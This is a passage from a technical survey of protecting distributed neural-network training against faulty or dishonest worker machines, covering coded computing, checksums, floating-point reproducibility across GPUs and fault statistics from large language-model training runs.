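The tests of DETOX, ByzShield and Aspis used image networks, and the two methods with overlapping data have been tried only on regression and handwritten digits. Robust rules without copies have at least been tested on language models. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) applies one to models with about 0.5 and 1.2 billion parameters. The workers fine-tuned these pretrained models to sort news stories into four topics and questions into ten. That is far easier than pretraining, in which a small bias can build up over many more steps.

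Fewer experiments have tested pretraining under attack. In the language-model runs of Gorbunov and colleagues, random checks removed the attackers, so the results provide little evidence about how well clipping alone would protect a long training run.

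## Can the data be coded instead, so that workers need not repeat each other's work?

The codes described so far combine gradients after the workers have computed them, so the workers have to repeat each other's computations. Coding the data first can avoid this. The coordinator mixes the shares of data into new shares of the same size, and each worker computes on one of these mixtures. For some kinds of calculation, the coordinator can then work out the answers for the original shares from the workers' answers.

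### Coding a matrix product

Suppose a matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), and the task is to multiply it by the vector (2, 1). Worker 1 takes the first row and gets 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. Worker 2 takes the second row and gets 7. Worker 3 takes the sum of the two rows, (4, 3), called a parity share, and gets 11. If worker 2 is late, the coordinator can still compute worker 2's answer as 11 − 4 = 7.

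Matrix multiplication can be coded because it is linear, so the result for a sum of rows is the sum of their results. With ten blocks of rows, a single parity worker that processes the sum of the blocks protects against the loss of any one of the 11 workers. It adds 10% to the computation, whereas a second copy of every block would add 100%.

Correcting an error takes a fourth worker with a different mixture, such as the first row plus twice the second, which is (7, 4) and gives 18. If worker 2 sends 9 instead of 7, the coordinator finds that 4 + 9 is 2 more than worker 3's answer, and that 4 + 2 × 9 is 4 more than worker 4's. An error by worker 1 would shift both comparisons equally, and an error by worker 3 or 4 would affect only one, so worker 2's answer must be 2 too high. A majority vote would need six workers to do the same, three for each row.

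If both factors are large matrices, the coordinator can code both. Split A into a top half A₁ and a bottom half A₂, and B into a left half B₁ and a right half B₂. Each worker gets its own number z and multiplies A₁ + zA₂ by B₁ + z²B₂. The result is

A₁B₁ + zA₂B₁ + z²A₁B₂ + z³A₂B₂.

This is a polynomial of degree 3 in z, and its four coefficients are the four blocks of the product AB. Four values determine such a polynomial, so any four workers are enough, and each does only a quarter of the full multiplication. Correcting one error takes six workers, whereas repeating each quarter three times would take 12.

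### Lagrange coded computing

*Lagrange Coded Computing* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2018) extended this idea to any function f that is a polynomial in the data. The data are split into K shares, and the coordinator must obtain the value of f for each one.

1. The coordinator finds a polynomial curve u(z), of degree at most K − 1, that passes through the K shares at K chosen values of z.
2. It sends each worker the value of the curve at some other z, which is a weighted mixture of all the shares.
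3. Each worker applies f to its mixture as if it were ordinary data.
4. The answers lie on the curve f(u(z)), which is also a polynomial. The coordinator works out this curve and reads off its values at the K original points.

For example, suppose the shares are 3 and 5, and f squares its input. The line u(z) = 2z + 1 equals 3 at z = 1 and 5 at z = 2. Workers at z = 3, 4 and 5 receive 7, 9 and 11, and return 49, 81 and 121. These answers lie on the parabola 4z² + 4z + 1, which equals 9 at z = 1 and 25 at z = 2. The coordinator now has both squares, although no worker has squared 3 or 5.

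The degree of f(u(z)) is at most K − 1 times the degree of f, and finding a curve takes one more point than its degree. Each late worker adds one to the number of workers needed, and each liar adds two. The full condition is

N ≥ (K + T − 1) × deg f + S + 2A + 1.

Here N is the number of workers, K the number of shares and deg f the degree of f. S is the number of workers that may be late, and A is the number that may return false answers. Up to T workers can pool everything they have received and still learn nothing about the data, because the coordinator mixes in T random shares. Setting T = 0 gives no privacy.

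Protecting against one more Byzantine worker therefore takes two extra workers, however many shares there are. Replication needs two more copies of every share, or 2K more workers for K shares. The coordinator also needs to encode the data only once, because the same mixtures work for every polynomial up to the planned degree. In training, f changes at each step because the model's parameters change, but the data stay the same.

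This is consistent with the proof that each share needs 2s + 1 copies to correct s errors, because "copies" there means the number of workers whose messages depend on the share. In a Lagrange code, every mixture contains a part of every share, so all N messages depend on each share, but each worker still does only one share's worth of computing.

### Where the saving ends

The saving depends on the degree of f. With ten shares, one liar, no late workers and no privacy, the condition gives these numbers.

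| Degree of f | Workers with a Lagrange code | Workers with three copies of each share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 30 |
| 2 | 21 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 39 | 30 |

The two methods need the same number of workers when (K − 1) × deg f + 2A + 1 equals K(2A + 1), which happens when deg f = 2A + 1, whatever the number of shares. A Lagrange code therefore needs fewer workers only if the degree of f is lower than the number of copies that a majority vote would need. Yu and colleagues use a variant that reduces to plain repetition when the degree is too high.

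A better code is unlikely to help much. Yu and colleagues proved that no scheme that mixes the data linearly can beat theirs for multilinear functions, such as products of matrices, which are linear in each factor. For other polynomials, their proof of optimality covers late workers but not workers that return false results.

In machine learning, linear regression fits this method best. For a share with inputs X and targets y, and a model with parameters w, the gradient is proportional to Xᵀ(Xw − y), which has degree 2 in the data. On Amazon's cloud, Yu and colleagues ran linear regression 2.4 to 4.3 times as fast as with gradient coding, and 6.8 to 13.4 times as fast as without any code. These tests dealt with slow workers, so they do not show how well the method corrects false answers in practice.

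Neural network gradients are generally not polynomials in the data. ReLU, a common nonlinear step, replaces negative numbers with zero. If two shares are 3 and −3, their parity share is 0, and ReLU returns 0 for it. The same happens with 5 and −5. But the correct outputs add up to 3 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the parity worker's answer does not determine that total.

A designer could replace each nonlinear step with a polynomial that approximates it. Jahani-Nezhad and Maddah-Ali (2020), in *Berrut Approximated Coded Computing*, mention an earlier system that did this for logistic regression, which has only one nonlinear step. In a deeper network, the degrees multiply from layer to layer. If each of ten layers squares its values, the output has degree 2¹⁰ = 1,024 in the input. With ten shares and one worker returning wrong results, a Lagrange code would need 9 × 1,024 + 3 =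 9,219 workers just to recover the outputs, and the gradient has a higher degree still. By comparison, three copies of each share would take 30 workers.

### Approximate answers for smooth functions

Jahani-Nezhad and Maddah-Ali keep the same encode, compute and decode steps but accept an approximate answer. Their method replaces the polynomial curves with a formula by the mathematician Jean-Paul Berrut. The coordinator estimates the result at a point z by taking a weighted average of the workers' answers. The answer from worker i, whose point is zᵢ, gets a weight proportional to (−1)ⁱ/(z − zᵢ), so the workers whose points are closest to z count most.

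Suppose three workers compute z² at −1, 0 and 1 and return 1, 0 and 1. At z = 0.5, their weights are −0.2, 0.6 and 0.6, so the estimate is 0.4, while the correct value is 0.25. More workers would bring the estimate closer.

Berrut's formula gives an estimate from however many answers arrive. In one simulation with 500 workers, 30 inputs and polynomials of degree 25, exact decoding would have needed 726 answers, more than there were workers, but the formula still gave usable results. The formula is also less sensitive to rounding than fitting a high-degree polynomial.

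The accuracy depends on how smoothly f(u(z)) changes between the workers' points. The error bound of Jahani-Nezhad and Maddah-Ali requires a continuous second derivative, so it does not cover ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero. The guarantee is weak even for smooth functions. With 101 workers, one of them late, the bound is about 1.3 times the largest second derivative of f(u(z)). Adding shares also tends to raise the bound, because the curve must pass through more points in the same interval and so bends more sharply.

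In practice the method did better than this bound suggests. Jahani-Nezhad and Maddah-Ali trained LeNet, a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, on three collections of small images. They used either three workers with one late or five workers with two late. Each worker computed gradients on blended images with blended labels. The coded runs reached a given accuracy sooner than runs with replicated data, because each worker processed one blend instead of two or three minibatches. The replicated runs caught up later and ended slightly more accurate.

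The training experiments measured model accuracy, not the error in the decoded gradients. Training on blended images can work well in its own right, so good accuracy does not prove the decoding was accurate. The experiments also included no workers that sent false gradients.

Text is harder to blend than images, because a mixture of two words is not a word. The coordinator could instead mix the vectors that a language model converts text into. But training usually changes these vectors at every step, so the coordinator would have to encode the data again each time.

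Late workers do less harm if they are late independently. *General Coded Computing in a Probabilistic Straggler Regime* (Moradi and Maddah-Ali, 2025) showed that the error depends mainly on the widest gap between the points of the workers that respond. If each of 1,000 workers is late with probability 0.1, about 100 are missing, but the longest run of consecutive missing workers is usually only about three. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound on the squared error for N workers then falls as 1/N² for Berrut's formula and as 1/N³ for general coded computing, a newer method that fits smooth curves to the answers.

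The tests used the function x sin x and the outputs of a LeNet-5 network. If machines on one network switch fail together, the coordinator should not give them neighbouring points.

### Approximate codes and false answers

Berrut's formula passes through every answer it receives, so a single false one distorts all the estimates near it. Moradi, Akbarinodehi and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Learning-Theoretic Foundation for General Coded Computing*, use a decoder that does not have to match the answers exactly. It chooses the curve that minimises

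(average squared distance to the answers) + λ × (total squared curvature).

A large λ makes the curve stiff, so a few false answers cannot bend it far, but a stiff curve also follows the honest answers less closely. With q false answers among N, the bound on the mean squared error has two main terms: one from the stiffness, proportional to λ^(3/4), and one from the false answers, proportional to (q/N)² × λ^(−1/2). They balance when λ is proportional to (q/N)^(8/5), and the bound is then of order (q/N)^(6/5). With ten false answers, increasing the number of workers from 100 to 1,000 lowers this bound by a factor of about 16.

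This decoder limits the influence of false answers without identifying the workers that sent them, much as robust aggregation does. The computation needed for decoding therefore grows only in proportion to the number of workers and inputs. But Moradi and colleagues also proved that if a fixed fraction of the workers return false answers, the decoder's worst-case error does not go to zero as the number of workers grows. Their upper bound assumes that false answers stay within a fixed range and that f has bounded first and second derivatives. The designer also has to know q to choose λ.

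The bound describes the case where the number of workers grows but the number of inputs stays fixed, and replication is hard to beat in that case. The tests had ten inputs, so with 1,000 workers the coordinator could give each input to 100 of them. A majority vote would then correct up to 49 false answers exactly, provided that honest copies agree. Smoothing's advantage is that small differences between honest workers do little harm.

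Moradi and colleagues tested the method on the function x sin x, for x between −12 and 12, and on a trained LeNet-5 network classifying handwritten digits. The attack placed false answers close to the points where the coordinator reads off its results. The error fell at least as fast as the bound predicts. The workers did not compute gradients in either test.

Another approach is to find and correct the false answers. In *On Securing Berrut Approximated Coded Computing Through Discrete Cosine Transforms*, Borah and Harshan (2025) chose different points for the workers, so that their answers almost form a codeword. The code comes from the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform in DRACO's decoder. If f(u(z)) were a polynomial with k coefficients and arithmetic were exact, M answers would be enough to correct ⌊(M − k)/2⌋ errors.

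For other functions, the polynomial leaves a remainder, which affects decoding like a small error from every worker. A larger k makes the remainder smaller but leaves fewer checks for finding workers that send false results. *Robust Berrut-Approximated Coded Computing via Discrete Cosine Transforms* (Borah and Harshan, 2026) shows how to choose k and how to assign points to the least trusted workers. Its analysis assumes that workers that send false results do not collude.

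In the 2025 test, 53 workers applied a function to four small matrices, and liars added random noise to their answers. With k = 43, the code could correct at most five errors, even under ideal conditions. The new decoder was more accurate than Berrut's formula alone, but its accuracy fell as the number of liars grew. Replication would again have done well, because 53 workers are enough for 13 copies of each matrix, and a majority vote among 13 corrects up to six errors exactly. The 2026 paper's examples include X sin X and 1/(1 − e^(−X)), again on small matrices.

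### Coding only the linear steps

A system can get exact answers from a function that isn't a polynomial by coding only its linear steps. Data and colleagues encode the data in this way for generalised linear models, which take a weighted sum of the inputs and pass it through a fixed function σ. Logistic regression is one example. Its gradient is proportional to Xᵀ(σ(Xw) − y), and the workers can compute it in two rounds:

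1. The workers multiply coded pieces of X by w. The coordinator corrects any errors and recovers Xw, which has one number per example.
2. The coordinator applies σ to each number and subtracts the targets y.
3. The workers multiply coded pieces of Xᵀ by the result, and the coordinator corrects any errors again to get the gradient.

Both multiplications have degree 1, where codes save the most. The method requires an extra round of messages, and the coordinator has to do the nonlinear step itself, but that step takes little computation.

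A neural network alternates repeatedly between linear and nonlinear steps. *CodeNet* (Dutta, Bai and colleagues, 2019) therefore codes each layer separately. It splits each layer's weight matrix W among many machines, and each training step uses W in three computationally intensive operations. The forward pass multiplies W by the layer's input x. The backward pass multiplies W by a vector δ, which measures how the layer's outputs should change. The update then adds ηδxᵀ to W, where η sets the size of the step.

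The weights change at every step, and re-encoding a whole matrix would take about as much work as multiplying by it. CodeNet avoids re-encoding because the update preserves the code. Suppose one machine holds W₁, another holds W₂ and a third holds W₁ + W₂. The first adds ηδ₁xᵀ and the second adds ηδ₂xᵀ. If the third adds η(δ₁ + δ₂)xᵀ, it still holds the sum of the other two. The machines therefore only have to encode short vectors.

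This shortcut depends on plain gradient descent. Adam scales each entry of the update separately, so the third machine could not compute its update from the sum δ₁ + δ₂ alone.

CodeNet does not code the nonlinear steps. Dutta and colleagues analyse one case in which only the three time-consuming operations can go wrong, on the grounds that everything else takes very little time. In another case, the nonlinear steps, the encoding and the decoding can also fail, and the system relies on two very short verification steps that must be error-free. CodeNet has no central coordinator, so it does not depend on a single trusted decoder, but it still needs some trusted computation.

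Dutta and colleagues tested CodeNet on a handwritten-digit recognition network with about 108 million weights, processing one example at a time. They injected errors with a probability of 0.0003 per node. CodeNet completed 2,000 steps on 38 nodes in 2,322 seconds and reached 89% accuracy. Replication took 14,140 seconds to reach the same accuracy on 40 nodes. Training without protection gave very poor accuracy.

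The replicated system was slow largely because it had only two copies, so it had to return to the last saved version of the model after every error. The difference would be smaller if errors were rarer. CodeNet also saved little hardware, using 38 nodes where replication used 40. One unprotected copy of the network would need about 20 nodes, so CodeNet's overhead was about 90%. A third copy would have allowed majority votes but raised replication's total to 60 nodes.

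Communication is another obstacle for large models. CodeNet checks for errors twice per layer in every training step, so a network with 80 layers would need 160 checks per step, each involving messages between machines. Gradient coding needs only one round of decoding per step.

### Checksums inside one machine

Coded matrix multiplication needs no extra messages within a single machine. The machine computes what the rows and columns of a product should add up to, then checks the actual product against these sums. Huang and Abraham proposed this method, called algorithm-based fault tolerance, in 1984, and Dutta and colleagues say coded computing evolved from it.

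For example, let the first matrix have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the second the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The columns of the first matrix add up to 4 and 6, and multiplying the row vector (4, 6) by the second matrix gives the expected column sums, 62 and 72. The rows of the second matrix add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying the first matrix by the column vector (11, 15) gives the expected row sums, 41 and 93.

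| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 50 | 93 |
| Expected sum | 62 | 72 | |

If a fault turns 43 into 53, row 2 and column 1 both add up to 10 too much. The faulty entry is where they cross, and the machine can correct it by subtracting 10. If the fault produces infinity instead, the difference is useless, but the machine can still recover the entry as 93 − 50 = 43.

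The extra arithmetic is small for large matrices. Multiplying two n × n matrices in the usual way takes n³ multiplications, and the expected sums take another 2n², which is about 0.05% more for n = 4,096 and 3% more for n = 64. The slowdown can be larger than this, because the machine also has to reread the matrices from memory to add up their entries.

*ATNChecker* (2024) applies such checks to attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others. The experiments fine-tuned four language models, BERT, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and RoBERTa, to decide whether two sentences have the same meaning. The experiments used four A100 GPUs, with a simulation for larger systems. To create faults, the test program inserted infinities, not-a-number values (NaNs) and near-infinite values at random positions in the output matrices. It made the near-infinite values by flipping an entry's most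 significant bit.

Such extreme faults are the easiest for a checksum to detect. Because of rounding, the sums rarely match exactly even when nothing is wrong, so the machine has to ignore small differences and can miss a small error.

Checksums also leave several parts of training unprotected. They can't check activation functions, normalisation or Adam's update, because the sum of the outputs can't be computed from the sum of the inputs. Softmax, the nonlinear step inside attention, can be partly checked, since its outputs must add up to 1, but many wrong outputs also add up to 1. Matrix products outside attention need their own checks. If a fault corrupts a matrix before the machine computes its checksums, the checksums will match the corrupted matrix.

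Nor do checksums protect against a malicious worker that computes them itself, since it can adjust them to match a false result.

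## Do honest workers return the same gradient?

DRACO's majority vote and the scheme of Hofmeister and colleagues both assume that honest workers return identical numbers when they process the same examples. On real hardware they often don't, because rounding errors depend on how the calculation is done.

### How rounding makes honest workers disagree

FP16, a 16-bit number format, can represent every whole number up to 2,048, but only the even ones from there to 4,096. Suppose two honest workers each add 2,048, 1 and 1 in FP16. The first adds from left to right and rounds 2,049 down to 2,048 after each addition, so its total is 2,048. The second adds the two ones first and gets 2,048 + 2 = 2,050. If the third worker in their group is faulty, the coordinator may receive three different messages and find no majority.

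A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads, and the order in which it combines their results can change from run to run. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) describes training the same small network 1,000 times on the same data, with only one operation whose order could vary. The losses were similar, but all 1,000 runs ended with different weights.

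Software can fix the order on one machine, which makes a program deterministic. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Open-1B*, distinguish this from bitwise reproducibility, where different kinds of machine also return identical bits. Several things stand in the way:

- Chips accumulate differently. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, found that Nvidia's Ampere chips add eight products to a running total and then the next eight, while the newer Hopper chips add all 16 at once and keep one more bit.
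- A chip can compute a × b + c with one rounding or with two.
- Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default.
- The same random seed produces different random numbers on different platforms.
- Ordinary data loaders change the order of the examples when the number of workers changes.

In one test by Badash and colleagues, multiplying two lists of four numbers gave 0.0020 on one Nvidia GPU and 0 on another. Identical chips can also give different results. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes GPU programs that add numbers in an order that depends on the batch size, so the result for one example can depend on how many others the chip processes with it.

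The disagreement can be far larger in reinforcement learning, where a language model trains on text it has just generated. The same paper cites measurements on a 7-billion-parameter model in which changing the batch size or the GPUs altered the length of the generated text by thousands of tokens. Two honest workers that each generate their own text would then compute gradients on different examples.

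### Accepting small differences

The simplest remedy is for the coordinator to treat two messages as equal if no entry differs by more than a tolerance τ. If rounding can make honest messages differ by up to δ, then τ must be at least δ, or the coordinator will flag honest workers as faulty. A cautious designer will set τ higher, since nobody knows δ exactly.

An attacker can exploit this margin by computing the honest gradient and shifting any entry by τ − δ in either direction. The result differs from every honest message by at most (τ − δ) + δ = τ, so the coordinator always accepts it.

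These shifts add up over many steps. If τ = 3δ, the attacker can shift an entry by 2δ at each step. After T steps of plain gradient descent with step size η, the attacker has moved the parameter by 2ηδT, whereas honest rounding errors in random directions would move it by only about ηδ√T. Over the 80,957 steps of Donaghy and colleagues' training run, the attacker's effect is about 570 times as large as that of honest rounding. In a bowl-shaped loss, later gradients counteract the shift, and the parameter settles where the true gradient cancels it. That point can be far from the minimum if the loss is nearly flat there.

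A threshold that looks tiny for one entry may also allow a large error across the whole vector. Open-1B, the model from that run, has 1.61 billion parameters, and its gradient had a median length of 0.129. Shifting every entry by 0.000001 produces an error of length 0.040, nearly a third of the median.

Adam makes matters worse because it divides each gradient entry by its recent typical size. If a parameter's true gradient is smaller than the tolerance, a shift too small to detect can produce full-sized steps. Donaghy and colleagues encountered an accidental version of this problem. Small but consistent gradients caused some trainable settings of their number format to drift, and after about 2,000 steps the gradient of the model's first block had grown to a length above 1,000.

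Rounding messages to a coarser grid before comparing them doesn't guarantee that honest copies match, since 0.4999 and 0.5001 round to different whole numbers. If honest copies differ by a millionth of the grid spacing, about one entry in a million will have copies on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. In a model with a billion parameters, that is 1,000 mismatches. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that computes in higher precision and records how one party rounded the values near a boundary, so that others can copy its choices. The records took 18 megabytes per step for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

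### Decoders that magnify rounding

Codes that combine messages with weights can also magnify rounding errors. If worker i's message is off by εᵢ and the coordinator multiplies it by aᵢ, the decoded gradient is off by the sum of all the aᵢεᵢ. This error is at most the largest message error times the sum of the weights' absolute values. In the three-worker code, which can recover the gradient as 2f₁ − f₂, that sum is only 3.

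It can be much larger in bigger systems. In *Binary Cyclic Gradient Coding*, Ou-azzou, Kissami and Bergou (2026) measured an average of about 20,000 for Tandon and colleagues' random cyclic code with 100 workers and 20 stragglers. If the workers sent their messages in bfloat16, which rounds values by up to 0.4%, the bound on the decoded error would be 78 times the length of the longest message. Even with 64-bit numbers, a code built from Reed–Solomon codes became so unstable with 24 stragglers that a text classifier reached 2% accuracy instead of 61.7%.

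Rounding also lets a dishonest worker send small errors that an error-checking decoder can't detect. In the four-worker code whose honest messages lie on a line, one check is that m₁ − 2m₂ + m₃ equals zero. If rounding can change each message by up to δ, this value can reach 4δ when everyone is honest, so the coordinator has to ignore values up to that size. When the other messages are nearly exact, worker 1 can shift its own by almost 4δ. If the coordinator then computes the gradient as 2m₁ − m₂, the error doubles to almost 8δ.

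DRACO's Fourier decoder leaves more room for hidden changes than this, because it checks only one random combination of each message's d entries. That combination includes the rounding errors from every entry, and their combined size grows with √d. A dishonest worker that alters a single entry can therefore hide a change roughly √d times as large as ordinary rounding error, which is over 30,000 times for a billion parameters.

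### Making every machine round alike

The alternative is to remove the differences by fixing the order of the operations that affect rounding, as Arun and colleagues' software library RepOps does. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum, so a GPU can compute different entries in parallel, as long as every chip adds the terms of each entry in the same order.

Arun and colleagues use the library in Verde, a system for a client that pays several providers to train the same model. If at least one provider is honest, the client gets the correct result. When the results differ, a referee with little computing power settles the dispute:

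1. Each provider sends hashes of its checkpoints, the states of the model that it saved along the way. The referee finds the first hash that differs, and the providers rerun that stretch with more frequent checkpoints. They repeat this until a single training step is left.
2. The providers hash the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step, and the referee finds the first operation on which they disagree.
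3. If they agree on its inputs but not on its output, the referee carries out the operation itself and rejects the provider that was wrong.

This resembles the matches of Hofmeister and colleagues, but it narrows down the steps of a program instead of the examples in a batch. It also compares many hashes per round, which takes fewer rounds than halving the range each time. With 20 checkpoints per round, the providers rerun less than 6% of the training. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

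In 2025 RepOps worked only with 32-bit numbers and on one GPU at a time. Donaghy and colleagues have since used it to pretrain Open-1B on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100 GPUs. They also had to fix the order of the data and the order in which the all-reduce adds the gradients. Random numbers depend only on the seed and a position, so they are the same whichever chip generates them.

Anyone can replay a step of this run on one consumer GPU, a Mac or an ordinary processor. The audit program computes the gradients of the 48 GPUs one after another, adds them in the same order as the cluster did, and compares the result with a published hash. Replaying the whole run on one machine would take far too long, so Donaghy and colleagues want many auditors to check a few steps each.

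The measured slowdowns, compared with ordinary PyTorch, are large.

| Task | Hardware | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, 32-bit | One A100 | 1.7× |
| The same | One T4 | 4.7× |
| Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 32-bit | One A100 | 2.3× |
| Open-1B, 8-bit | 8 H100s | 6.8× |
| Open-1B, 8-bit | 48 H100s | 5.2× |
| Open-1B's design, 16-bit | 8 H100s | 12.2× |

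The Llama figures look better partly because the ordinary runs used for comparison also used slow 32-bit arithmetic. Open-1B was compared with a run in fast 16-bit arithmetic, which most large training runs use. Open-1B also ended with a loss about 0.2 higher than the same design trained in 16 bits. At a slowdown of 5.2, three voting copies would use almost 16 times as much computing time as one ordinary run.

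Determinism adds much less overhead on a single type of chip than across different hardware. *DASH* (2026) reports that determinism can lower attention throughput by up to 37.9%, and presents a schedule that makes the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast. It also describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports that keeping the order of operations fixed for every batch size lowers matrix-multiplication throughput by about 20%, and that DeepSeek-V4's training system is deterministic from end to end. A company that gives copies only to identical chips with identical software can therefore get matching bits with a moderate slowdown, while a project that relies on volunteers' machines must accept the greater overhead of reproducibility across hardware.

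### Imitating the chip afterwards

Badash and colleagues reproduce the GPU's unmodified arithmetic on an ordinary processor. Nvidia doesn't fully document how its chips round, so the researchers worked it out by testing the chips with specially chosen inputs. For example, they made two products cancel, added a very small third product, and shrank it until it vanished from the result. The point at which it vanished showed how many bits the chip keeps while adding.

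Their simulator matched the chips exactly on 100,000 random products of 16 × 16 matrices. It doesn't slow the training run, but checking is slow. A laptop-class processor took 41 to 53 seconds to simulate one product of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, which a modern GPU computes in less than a millisecond. That is acceptable for a referee who checks a single operation, but not for a coordinator that checks every step. The simulator covers only matrix multiplication, and the auditor has to know which GPU did the work.

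### A separate tolerance for every operation

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) allows results to differ within a tolerance set for each operation, where rounding errors are small and predictable. If a challenger's results differ by more than this, the two parties narrow the dispute down to one operation, as in Verde.

The tolerance can come from theory or from measurement. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 4,096 numbers one after another causes an error of at most about 0.00024 times the sum of their absolute values, a bound that assumes every rounding error goes in the same direction. A probabilistic bound, which holds at least 99.93% of the time, is 16 times tighter. Yao and colleagues also measured how much each operation's results differed across four types of GPU and multiplied the largest differences by three. For language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller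 than the theoretical bounds.

They then tested an attacker who knew all the tolerances. The attacker adjusted the results of many operations at once, staying within the tolerances, to make the model predict a chosen target. The table shows the highest success rate for any group of targets.

| Tolerance | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case theory | 58.6% | 0% | 12.6% |
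| Probabilistic theory | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Measured differences | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The measured tolerances still worked when Yao and colleagues made them up to three times as loose, and they caused no false alarms on 1,000 honest inputs. The system added 0.3% to the running time of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. If the theoretical bound doesn't settle a dispute, a committee recomputes the disputed operation and votes, so the system still needs an honest majority, but only for that operation.

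These attacks tried to change one prediction in a single pass through a trained model. In training, an attacker could push in the same direction at every step, and the tests provide little evidence of what that would achieve. The tests also used 32-bit numbers. Rounding a value to bfloat16 can cause an error 65,536 times as large as rounding it to 32 bits, so 16-bit training would probably need much looser tolerances.

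### Compressed gradients

Workers often compress their gradients to save bandwidth, for example by sending only the entries largest in magnitude. For a code, this has the same effect as very coarse rounding. Suppose two partial gradients are (3, 2) and (−3, 2), which sum to (0, 4). If each worker sends only its largest entry in magnitude, the coordinator receives (3, 0) and (−3, 0), which sum to (0, 0). Compressing the sum would have given (0, 4).

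A decoder with large weights magnifies these errors, just as it magnifies rounding errors. Ou-azzou and colleagues avoid this with a code for stragglers in which every weight is 0 or 1. With six workers, two of which may be late, the code assigns shares as the cyclic scheme does, but each worker sends a plain sum. Workers 1 and 4 hold shares 1 to 3 and 4 to 6, so together they cover the batch exactly once. Workers 2 and 5 also do this, as do workers 3 and 6. Two late workers can delay at most two of these three pairs, so the coordinator can always add the two messages from a complete pair.

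The result is the same as if each worker in that pair had compressed its own half of the batch without any code. The errors still add up, but the decoder does not magnify them.

In tests with 100 workers, 20 of them late, each message kept only 5% of its entries. A simple classifier of handwritten digits reached 89.4% accuracy with the new code, 89.3% with fractional repetition, which also uses plain sums, and 19.6% with the random cyclic code. Without compression, it reached 91.5%.

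The new cyclic code did better than fractional repetition when each share contained mostly one kind of digit. In fractional repetition, every complete set of workers divides the batch in the same way. The cyclic code divides it differently in each set, so the coordinator can choose the set with the smallest compression error. This raised accuracy by 5 percentage points on the digits, but made almost no difference on two of the four datasets. All the tests used simple regression models, and none included workers that sent false gradients.

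### Which codes need matching bits

Codes for stragglers work with inexact arithmetic as long as their weights are small, because the decoded gradient then has only a small error, as it would in ordinary training.

Repetition with 2s + 1 copies can also work when honest gradients don't match bit for bit, if the coordinator replaces the majority vote with a coordinate-wise median. At most s of a group's messages are faulty, so the s + 1 lowest values for any parameter include an honest one, and so do the s + 1 highest. The median therefore always lies between two honest values, so an attacker can move it only within the range of honest rounding. Nobody has to choose a threshold.

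This fails when honest copies differ by more than rounding, as they can when workers generate text separately. Compression can also turn a rounding difference into a larger one. If two entries are almost equal, a difference in the last bit can decide which one a worker sends, so the coordinator should take the median before anything is compressed, or make sure the bits match.

Schemes with only s + 1 copies depend much more on reproducible arithmetic, because they must decide whether two messages agree. If they allow a tolerance, a dishonest worker can spread a large false total over 10,000 examples and keep the error on each one within it. The coordinator's arithmetic has to match too. If the coordinator recomputes one example alone, it may get different bits from an honest worker that processed the example in a batch. Random checks also depend on reproducible arithmetic, as does Aspis,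 which links workers only if their answers match.

Even reproducible hardware is not enough for codes that locate errors among workers with different shares. Each worker combines its partial gradients differently and rounds the result, so the checks are never exactly zero. The workers could convert their partial gradients to whole numbers and combine those exactly, but the partial gradients would still have to match across workers. Methods that use overlapping data with a robust rule avoid the problem because they do not require honest messages to be equal.

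If honest workers' gradients match bit for bit, workers can also send much less data for a vote. For a model with 72 billion parameters in 16 bits, each gradient is 144 gigabytes. Every worker in a group can send a 32-byte hash of its gradient instead. The coordinator finds the majority hash, fetches the full vector from one of the workers that sent it, and checks that the vector has the same hash. A group of three then sends 144 gigabytes instead of 432. Hashes don't work if the vote allows small differences between vectors, because changing a single bit changes the whole hash, and comparing two hashes doesn't show how close the vectors are. Hashing added about six seconds to each step of Open-1B's training and lowered throughput on 48 GPUs by 22%, though Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove nearly all of this overhead by computing the hashes on the GPUs.

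## Which faults occur when large models are trained?

If all healthy machines round identically, a mismatch between two copies of a computation can only come from a real fault. The number of copies a code then needs depends on whether faults are erasures (missing results) or errors (wrong results), and on how many occur at once. Companies have published enough about their training runs to estimate both roughly for accidental faults, but not for deliberate attacks.

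### Most failures are visible

Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 GPUs. *MoFa* (2025), by the AIH Training Team, cites 419 unexpected failures in 54 days of that run, about one every three hours. More than half came from GPU problems. The rate per GPU is low, about one failure every six years, but a single failed GPU can halt the job.

Meta attributed six interruptions in those 54 days to silent data corruption, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025). That is about one for every 3.5 million GPU-hours. The paper also cites Google's estimate that such an event occurred every week or two during Gemini training.

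*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller breakdown, covering 778,135 language-model training jobs of all sizes over three months. The table leaves out restarts that engineers made on purpose.

| Incident | Count | What a code would face |
|---|---|---|
| Errors reported by the GPU software | 19,968 | Erasure |
| Other visible failures, such as a full disk or a network fault | 19,719 | Erasure |
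| Job hangs without an error message | 5,506 | Erasure, at first from an unknown worker |
| Training slows down | 442 | Late answers |
| NaN (not-a-number) values | 148 | Error that is easy to spot |

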